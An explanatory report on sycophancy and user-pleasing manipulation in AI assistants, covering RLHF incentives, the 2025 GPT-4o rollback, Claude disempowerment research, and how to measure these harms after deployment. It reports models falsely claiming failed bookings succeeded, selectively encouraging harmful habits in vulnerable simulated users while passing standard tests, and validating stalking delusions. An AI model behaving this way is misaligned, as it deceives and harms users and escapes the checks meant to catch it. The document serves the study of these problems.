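# Signs of user-pleasing manipulation in the real-world use of AI assistants

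## What user-pleasing manipulation is and why tests before release can miss it

User-pleasing manipulation is behaviour by an AI assistant that wins a user's approval by influencing them in ways that do not serve their interests, whether or not the system intends it. The best-studied behaviour of this kind is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or merits support. One cause of both is that companies train assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini partly on people's approval, and people tend to approve of agreement. Developers test for unwanted behaviour before they release a model, but the tests can miss it. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update that had done well in its tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

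### How approval becomes a training signal

A developer first trains a language model on a large body of text, then adjusts its behaviour in a second phase called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this phase for ChatGPT. Engineers first tune the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model responds.

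Human approval can enter an assistant's training in more than one way. Paid raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they would pick. Users also rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In both cases, the score reflects what the person could see and feel at that moment. A student who pastes in a weak essay will probably enjoy praise more than a list of faults. If enough students rate answers that way, praise scores higher, even though the list would have helped them get a better mark.

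Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this difference between pleasing and helping in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, some people received replies that endorsed their side of a personal conflict and others received replies that did not. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in two of the experiments those who received them rated themselves 13% more likely to use the AI again. The endorsing replies also left people more certain that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

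A modest taste for agreement can turn into a strong habit of agreeing. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let p be the share of answers that endorse it before training. For small β, that share changes by approximately

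β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers).

The sign of the last bracket determines whether the share of agreeing answers rises or falls. Suppose 30% of answers agree at the start, and each gets exactly one unit more reward than each correcting answer. The agreeing share rises to 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. The change also depends on the factor p(1 − p), so training amplifies agreement very little if the model almost never endorses the falsehood to begin with.

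Studies differ on how strongly raters favour agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work on HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworker comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this preference and separated warranted agreement from unwarranted. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one more often than it was the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

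That weakens the claim that raters simply prefer flattery. It does not contradict Shapira's condition, which concerns only prompts where the user is wrong, and the datasets differ on those prompts. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the gap was largest in Chatbot Arena, the setting that most resembles a thumbs-up button, at 23.4 points. It was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and minus 2.3 in Community Alignment.

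Training can reward sycophancy even without human votes, because developers also use language models as judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because judges applying them tended to favour sycophantic answers. They then had a model write grading rubrics for these values. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validate the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained with rubrics that stressed these values showed unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of its replies, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics stressed the opposite.

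### Influence and intent

An assistant should agree when a user's sum is correct, so any measure of sycophancy needs an independent standard for judging the user's claim, plan or poem. Manipulation is in one way broader than sycophancy, because an assistant can win approval without agreeing with the user.

The clearest demonstration comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Admitting the error brought bad ratings. After a few rounds of training, the model reported bookings that had not happened or suggested that the trip might be a poor idea. In another setting, built around therapy-like conversations,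 only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. The trained model used cues in users' backgrounds to identify that 2%, encouraged their harmful habits, and gave the other users appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored no worse than before. The experiment shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but it does not estimate how often this happens in commercial products, since the users were simulated and the researchers call some of the set-ups unrealistic.

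Nobody in that experiment wanted a manipulative model, but training produced the outputs that the reward favoured. It is hard to tell whether the model intended anything, even with privileged access to its reasoning. When Williams and colleagues gave their models a hidden scratchpad, they mostly saw reasoning that justified whatever the training had rewarded. A company's usage logs provide even less evidence of intent. They contain messages, ratings, edits and return visits, which are evidence of behaviour and sometimes of outcomes, but they don't record motives. The definition above therefore leaves intent aside and is based on the influence and the user's interests, which an outsider can in principle check.

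### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had updated it several times since its launch in May 2024. For the next update, engineers combined candidate changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

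Results from offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions and no users, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare the versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

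In a last check, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and felt that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish with validation. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the positive numbers were the deciding factor.

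The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints started immediately. When one user jokingly asked about opening a soggy cereal café, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Flattery was less serious than the other behaviour OpenAI itself described, which was that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

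OpenAI staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and what they saw led the company to change the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, late on Sunday the 27th. According to a hacker's post reported by Fortune (2025), the earlier prompt had included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". On Monday the 28th the company began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours.

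In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then. OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May.

The restored version, from late March, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman said had made the chatbot too sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained available for many months afterwards. When OpenAI set its retirement for 13 February 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it every day, Fortune (2026) reported, and some of them protested.

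OpenAI said its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and its A/B tests lacked signals that would have shown the behaviour in enough detail. None of its required pre-deployment checks tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over testers' impressions. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such qualitative grounds, even when the metrics look good.

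OpenAI had data from real use before the launch, not just laboratory tests, but those data were misleading. Its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all of which can improve when an assistant becomes more flattering. A larger trial with the same measures would only have made the company more confident in its mistake. Whether real-use data help depends mainly on whether the company computes a statistic that can fall when users are pleased but badly served.

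### What laboratory tests leave out

Still, the offline tests did miss the behaviour, and there are general reasons to expect that.

Most tests are short, typically a single question, sometimes followed by a challenge such as "Are you sure?", put to a model that has no history with the person asking. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that violates those safeguards.

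Tests also tend to omit what the assistant knows about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested models with that context included. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used the study's chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, for whatever they would normally ask an AI. They averaged 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from posts to a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each account ended with some version of "Was I wrong?". By the study's strict standard, a reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the user was at fault. Another model applied this standard, and its judgments matched those of the majority of human annotators 81.5% of the time.

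Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a participant's actual conversations, and with a memory profile summarizing the user from those conversations. The changes below are regression coefficients on a yes/no outcome, so you can read them as percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with user's conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
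| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A test without memory would have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro the least sycophantic of the five models, but its sycophancy rose the most when it was given a user profile. The cause of this rise is less certain than its size, because the prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may have more effect than the personal details. For some models, even long, unrelated synthetic conversations raised agreement (by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout). The sample was small and made up of students, and the researchers had to build their own memory profiles because companies do not expose theirs.

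In a larger study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect in the same direction. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before the question raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect, and a long run of unrelated science questions slightly lowered the rate, which does not fit Jain's result with synthetic conversation. But both studies suggest that sensitivity to a profile differs greatly between models, so developers have to measure it for each one.

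Tests may also miss manipulation because the testers usually have nothing at stake. In Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own prompts, the preference for agreeable answers grew from 7.8 points when the user's claim mattered little to 16.3 when it mattered a lot. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests, the same comparison showed a drop from 12.5 points to 2.9. We would expect this pattern if people are less swayed by flattery when judging for someone else, but the datasets differ in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive. A real stake also doesn't increase every effect of sycophancy. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies raised people's belief that they were right by 43 to 62% in imagined dilemmas, but by 25% in a live chat about a conflict from their own lives.

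A rater scores an answer within seconds or minutes, while advice to confront a manager or stop a course of treatment may take weeks to go wrong. Williams and colleagues list this short-sightedness among the reasons feedback is easy to game. It affects tests before release as much as training, because both score answers before the outcome of the advice is known.

Finally, the situations in which pleasing users does the most damage are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 90% chance of containing none. Developers therefore collect hard cases on purpose to test whether a model can fail, but these cases cannot show how often it fails in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that error rates on its own hard cases do not represent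 average traffic.

Newer methods close part of the gap by testing on real conversations. In Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's last reply with one from the candidate model, and counts the undesired behaviour. After release it repeats the count on live traffic. The trial covered roughly 1.3 million conversations and four models of the GPT-5 series, according to the news site The Decoder. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance and, where the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. The paper also found that models identified the simulated conversations as tests no more often than they did real traffic, a result it did not find for traditional evaluations. But the simulated conversation ends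 with the new reply, so OpenAI can't learn how users would respond, or what they would do the following week, until the model is released.

### Signals from real use, and their units

The remaining option is to look for manipulation after release, using deployment signals, which are statistics computed over many real users or conversations. Some signals come from users' own judgments. A company can compare ratings given at the time of an answer with later ratings of the same help, and can count the turns in which users dispute the assistant or regret following it. Other signals come from patterns of use, such as how many people return after 30 days and how many seem unable to stop. Signals also come from outside the product, through complaints that reach regulators, courts and journalists. Automated analysis can sort conversations by theme and count them without a person reading each one.

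Prevalence, the share of messages, conversations or users that show a behaviour, can differ several-fold depending on which unit is counted. For example, 1,000 users might each have five conversations, with ten assistant replies in each. If ten users receive one harmful reply apiece, the rate is 0.02% of replies, 0.2% of conversations and 1% of users. If one user receives all ten in a single conversation, the rate per reply is still 0.02%, but only 0.1% of users are affected, and that one person may be in serious trouble. A rate per message measures how often the model misbehaves, but not how the harm is spread among users.

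OpenAI's figures from October 2025 show how much a rate per message can differ from a rate per user. Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared in 0.03% of messages and among 0.15% of the users active in a given week. Possible psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of weekly users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries translated into 560,000 people. A rate per user also depends on the period, since more people will have had at least one such conversation in a month than in a week. OpenAI also reported that an update had cut inadequate responses by 65% in challenging mental health conversations. That figure covers only those conversations, so it doesn't measure how common they are.

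## How conversations are analysed in bulk without people reading them

Employees can't produce figures like OpenAI's by reading messages themselves, because the largest assistants handle millions a day, many of them private and some distressing. A language model can analyse the conversations instead, so that people see only counts and summaries. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of this kind that Anthropic built for conversations with Claude. The tool is now called Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026).

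### From a conversation to a cluster

A bulk analysis starts with a random sample of conversations, and the sampling method affects every rate that follows. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled conversations directly, which gave each one the same chance of selection. At other times they sampled the assistant's replies and kept the conversation each reply came from, which made a conversation with 100 replies roughly 100 times as likely to be included as a conversation with one. If flattery builds up over long exchanges, sampling by reply will find more of it.

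The tool then answers a fixed set of questions, called facets, about each conversation. Ordinary code can answer simple ones, such as how many turns it had, but others need a model, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" In the 2024 version, Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, answered these in at most two sentences and was instructed to leave out names and other identifying details. If someone asked whether to forgive a brother who missed their wedding, the answer might be that the user wanted advice on a conflict with a relative. The later steps use that answer instead of the conversation.

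Where a facet is numeric or multiple-choice, the tool simply tallies the answers. Open-ended answers need grouping. An embedding model turns each one into a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats until the groups settle. Each round reduces (or at least does not increase) the total

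Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²,

where xᵢ is the embedding of answer i and μ₍c(i)₎ is the centre of its cluster. Every answer has to go somewhere, so an odd conversation joins the nearest group even if it fits badly. There can be thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret, because they would indicate how much coordinated abuse could pass through without forming a cluster of its own.

Next, a stronger model receives 50 random answers from each cluster and the 50 nearest answers from outside it. The model then writes a short name and a two-sentence description of the cluster that distinguish it from the outside answers.

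Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so the tool groups them into a hierarchy. A model proposes broader categories for groups of neighbouring clusters, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to a category and renames the categories to match their contents. The number of clusters shrinks by about the same factor at each level, (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1)), where n_base and n_top are the numbers of clusters at the bottom and top and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the factor is 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 clusters. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations with a hierarchy of this size cost $48.81.

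### Privacy layers and validation

Four layers keep private information away from the analyst:

1. The model that answers the facets has instructions to omit private information.
2. The tool discards clusters below an aggregation threshold, a minimum number of separate accounts and of conversations.
3. The model that describes the clusters has instructions to omit private information too.
4. A model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

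These layers do not provide a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which is difficult to apply to free text. Tamkin and colleagues instead audited 5,000 conversations, using a model to score text from 1 (identifies an individual or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the facet answers. No finished cluster description scored below 4. The auditing model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

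For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the aggregation thresholds and the final audit. A small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to accounts and read conversations flagged for breaking Anthropic's rules.

Accuracy is harder to test than privacy, since nobody knows the true mix of topics in real traffic. Tamkin and colleagues therefore had Claude write 19,476 synthetic transcripts in 15 languages on 20 known topics. The tool clustered them without seeing the topics, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the transcripts under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. Both figures may overstate the tool's accuracy on real conversations, because Claude both wrote and sorted the transcripts, and real conversations are messier. But in a check of 200 real conversations, human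 reviewers found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some requests out.

All of this concerns topics, which are usually clear from the text, but whether an assistant agreed too readily often depends on facts that the conversation doesn't contain. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the 2024 accuracy figures do not cover facets that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. The 94% figure therefore doesn't show how well the tool detects sycophancy.

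### The disempowerment study

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took on that harder kind of judgment in *Who's in Charge?*, the fullest application of the tool to harms of this sort. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are. The researchers therefore graded disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user in one of these ways:

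- **Reality distortion potential:** the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, for example by asking it to rule on whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, such as what to write to an estranged parent.

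These categories overlap only partly with user-pleasing manipulation, so the study's figures are neither a minimum nor a maximum for sycophancy. An assistant that confirms a delusion is extremely sycophantic, but someone who asks for a finished apology and sends it without reading it may be at risk of action distortion even if the assistant never flatters them. The grading instructions also exclude bad advice on creative decisions from reality distortion, so an assistant could overpraise a dull novel without affecting that rate.

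The sample contained 1,499,397 interactions from Claude.ai consumer accounts, collected between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those where the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233, or 7.35%. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. For reality distortion, letting a minor factual error pass is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information is severe. Length, stakes and user resistance can shift the grade.

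Anthropic published approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rate of severe reality distortion potential was 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations, although other assistants may well behave differently from Claude.

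Results varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, though the chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness, and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The 8% for relationship advice is not directly comparable with the 0.076%, because it includes moderate cases and all three kinds of distortion. Across the whole sample, 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, 7,883 for value judgment distortion and 13,172 for action distortion. Depending on how much these groups overlap, that is between 0.9% and 1.9% of all conversations, so the rate for relationships is roughly four to nine times the average. Because rates vary by topic, the overall rate would fall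 if more programmers signed up, even if the assistant treated everyone the same as before.

#### How the distortion came about

Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism of reality distortion. The second most common was false precision, in which the assistant gives confident detail about something nobody can know, such as what an ex-partner secretly feels. Outright fabrication was rarer. In one severe cluster, the assistant treated technical glitches and coincidental timing as proof that people were stalking the users, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users asked whether they were crazy, took each answer as further evidence, and returned with a larger conspiracy. In most clusters of this kind, the conversations escalated.

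Anthropic stresses that people usually sought the answers Claude gave them. That makes "manipulation" a less clear fit, but people who ask for validation don't necessarily benefit from it. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average, as one would expect if the behaviour pleases people.

The ranking of the mechanisms deserves less confidence than the prevalence rates because it depends on several steps of interpretation. The researchers had a model write a description of each conversation, grouped the descriptions into 132 clusters, and had Claude label each cluster's mechanism. They then used cluster sizes to estimate how common each mechanism was.

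The study also graded four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, reliance on the assistant, and a tendency to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential generally rose with each factor. The grading method could explain part of this pattern, since the same model assigned both sets of grades from the same transcript and may have graded alarming conversations high on both.

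#### Checks against human labels

To check Claude Opus 4.5's grading, a person labelled 50 English-language conversations on the three kinds of potential and the four amplifying factors, which gave 350 ratings. Users had submitted these conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers oversampled severe cases. The model gave the same grade as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

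The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, a grader that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

Fifty conversations are also too few to establish a rate as low as 0.076%. That rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screen. If the grader wrongly marked one in 200 of the screened conversations as severe, there would be about 550 false alarms, almost half the total. The screen also misses cases. In a test on 5,000 submitted conversations, it discarded 12% of those that the full grader rated moderate or severe on any scale. The study's narrow confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for these mistakes. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture, not a precise measurement. The study is good evidence that such conversations occur and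 are concentrated in personal topics, but weaker evidence for the exact rate.

### How the instrument errs

Because a model answers whatever question it is given, a small change in wording can change the result. In its guidance, Anthropic warns most strongly against facets that force the model to name a problem in every conversation.

An analyst who wants to measure flattery might write the facet "In what way does the assistant flatter the user?" Suppose one sampled user asked for a pancake recipe in grams instead of cups, and the assistant replied "Happy to help!" and converted it correctly. The question doesn't offer "it doesn't" as an answer, so the model might describe the assistant's enthusiasm as flattery. Across 10,000 conversations, the analyst would collect 10,000 descriptions of flattery. The clustering step would sort them into groups, and the report would appear to show that the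 assistant flatters everyone.

The question could be repaired by splitting it in two. The first part is multiple-choice: "Does the assistant praise or endorse something the user said, planned or made more strongly than the conversation supports? Answer yes, no or cannot tell. Count courtesy, and agreement with a correct statement, as no." The second part applies only where the answer is yes: "What did the assistant endorse, and what in the conversation counted against it?" The pancake recipe now drops out at the first part. The share of yes answers gives the rate, and the clusters only illustrate the behaviour behind it. This follows Anthropic's advice to offer an explicit "n/a" option or filter the conversations first, and to use fixed categories to measure prevalence. The disempowerment study both screened its conversations and included a grade of "none". The repaired facet still has a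 weakness, because the model may judge the assistant's praise to be well supported if a user describes a business plan but leaves out the debts.

Even careful instructions can lead to misclassified conversations. Sharma and colleagues wrote a detailed scale for conversations in which users treat the assistant as an authority over them, for example by calling it "Master". The scale also flagged conversations in which users made the assistant call *them* "Master". This reversed relationship was the second most common type among the conversations flagged as moderate or severe.

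Cluster descriptions also tend to make conversations sound worse than they are. The model that writes them is prompted to be specific about harmful behaviour and to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe it. This suits a safety team looking for abuse, which would rather have a false alarm than miss something, but it is less suitable for measuring how often an assistant misbehaves. According to Anthropic, ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". A cluster's name may also reflect its most worrying conversations more than its typical ones. The finding that sycophantic validation was the leading mechanism relies on such descriptions, so these problems bear directly on it.

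Cluster sizes are unstable too. One behaviour can split into several clusters if the model describes it in different ways, and small groups with little in common may be merged. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic.

During development, Sharma and colleagues noticed that cluster summaries did not always match the underlying transcripts, and that the grades sometimes appeared to contradict the summaries.

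An analyst would normally catch such errors by reading a few dozen conversations, but the privacy design prevents this, and Anthropic acknowledges that mistakes are therefore hard to detect. Its staff refine their questions over several weeks. Analysts can also test a question first on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where anyone can compare the model's answers with the text. However, WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. In one study by outside researchers, Anthropic withdrew all the results for one facet because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had made the descriptions misleading.

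Some classifications can be checked against an independent record. Anthropic used a model to classify sessions of its programming tool, Claude Code, and compared the labels with automatic logs. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in the logs. No such record exists for judgments about personal matters, such as whether a user's brother deserved forgiveness. The practical way to check those is to have people read conversations that users have agreed to share, as the disempowerment study did, though those users may not be typical.

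### What a single transcript cannot show

A user might ask for a message ending a relationship, receive a harsh one from the assistant, and reply "perfect". The transcript would not show whether the user then sent the message, softened it or deleted it the next day.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs within conversations that potential harm had become actual, such as an expression of regret or an action based on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%, and none for value judgments. They regard these figures as probable lower bounds, since people often don't come back to report what happened, and someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to complain about it. Their check on this part of the grader was also more limited, because they had only a handful of positive examples.

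The study examined each conversation on its own, without linking a user's conversations together. If someone asks on ten evenings whether their partner is lying, and gets a slightly too confident answer each time, the conversations would appear as ten mild cases. A researcher who could link them might see the person's belief grow stronger.

Even a complete record of what the user did next would not show what they would have done without the assistant's answer. The person who sent the harsh message might have written a crueller one alone, in which case the assistant limited the damage. Or they might have called a friend who talked them out of it, in which case the assistant contributed to the damage. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison with similar people who received a different answer or none.

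## Immediate ratings against later satisfaction

A user who acts on an assistant's answer often learns something the transcript could not contain, such as how a message was received or whether a product worked. A company can therefore ask for a verdict twice, once when the assistant answers and again a week or a month later. The approval gap compares the two:

approval gap = share of conversations that users approve at once − share of the same conversations that they approve later.

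### Reading the gap

Suppose a company randomly assigns users to its current model or a candidate model, then asks both groups about the advice they received. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Approve at once | Approve a week later | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| New | 86% | 72% | 14 points |

The new model leads by six points on immediate ratings but trails by six a week later. A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would release it, much as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

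Approval fades for ordinary reasons, such as novelty wearing off or a sound plan failing, so the old model's two-point gap does not mean that it misled 2% of its users. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), participants set goals with a chatbot, with a questionnaire or in a control condition, then rated how likely they would be to recommend the experience. The chatbot's lead over the control condition fell from 0.86 standard deviations to 0.32 two weeks later, even though, as the title says, the chatbot improved goal progress.

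Comparing two models removes this ordinary fading, provided it affects both equally. Write each gap as f + m, where f is the fading that would happen anyway and m is the part caused by answers that pleased more than they helped. Then

(f + m_new) − (f + m_old) = m_new − m_old,

which is 12 points in the example. The company learns how much worse the new model is without having to know f. That is why a change in the gap is more informative than its level. The comparison requires similar users, the same question, the same delay and the same weeks of the year.

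The gap between immediate and later approval can still mislead if a report omits the later figure. A model with 92% approval immediately and 82% later has a ten-point gap, but its users end up happier than the old model's. A rude model with 60% approval both times has no gap, despite its lower approval.

The gap is also a net figure, the share of users who turn against the answer minus the share who come to like it. The new model's 14 points might therefore be 18% turning against the answer and 4% coming to like it. The second group matters because frank advice often looks better after a week. If the old model's figures were 8% and 6%, the gap would have grown by 12 points. With 1,000 users of each model answering both times, the standard error of that change would be about 1.8 points, so a follow-up survey of that size would be enough to detect the problem.

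### What users of Claude rated highly

For the disempowerment study, Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. They did not collect later ratings from the same users. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of positive ratings than the baseline for all three kinds of potential, and the pattern was consistent across topics.

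In conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings fell well below the baseline when users' value judgments or actions had gone wrong, but stayed above it when users had adopted false beliefs.

Part of this split follows from how the researchers identified harm. They could often tell that an action had gone wrong because the user expressed regret. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that the assistant drafted or coached, and then written things like "it wasn't me". Someone who writes that will probably click thumbs down. The evidence of a false belief, however, was often gratitude, such as "you've opened my eyes". In another group of about 50, users had accepted conspiracy theories and similar distortions, and most still believed them. Some appeared to have ended relationships or prepared public announcements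 because of these beliefs.

A rating can reflect harm only after the user has noticed it. If someone sends a cruel message and loses a friend, a second rating a week later can reveal the harm, because their lower approval widens the gap between the immediate and later ratings. Someone who has become convinced that their neighbours are spying on them approves both times, so the gap doesn't reveal the harm. They may even become more grateful as the belief grows. A company would therefore see high, stable approval after a lasting delusion as well as after excellent advice.

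The data are also limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, only people who choose to rate appear in the sample, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid reply.

Users' preferences do not automatically carry over into a model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to select among them. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not change the share of disempowering ones much, so the reward model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies or counteract it.

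### How people rate an assistant that disagrees

Observational ratings can't separate the effect of agreement from that of the topic or the person, but researchers can do so by randomly assigning people to assistants that differ in how readily they agree.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful. Two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and a baseline version had no special instructions. The researchers first tested all four on factual questions while a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer. The objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. The four were about equal on ordinary knowledge questions without pressure.

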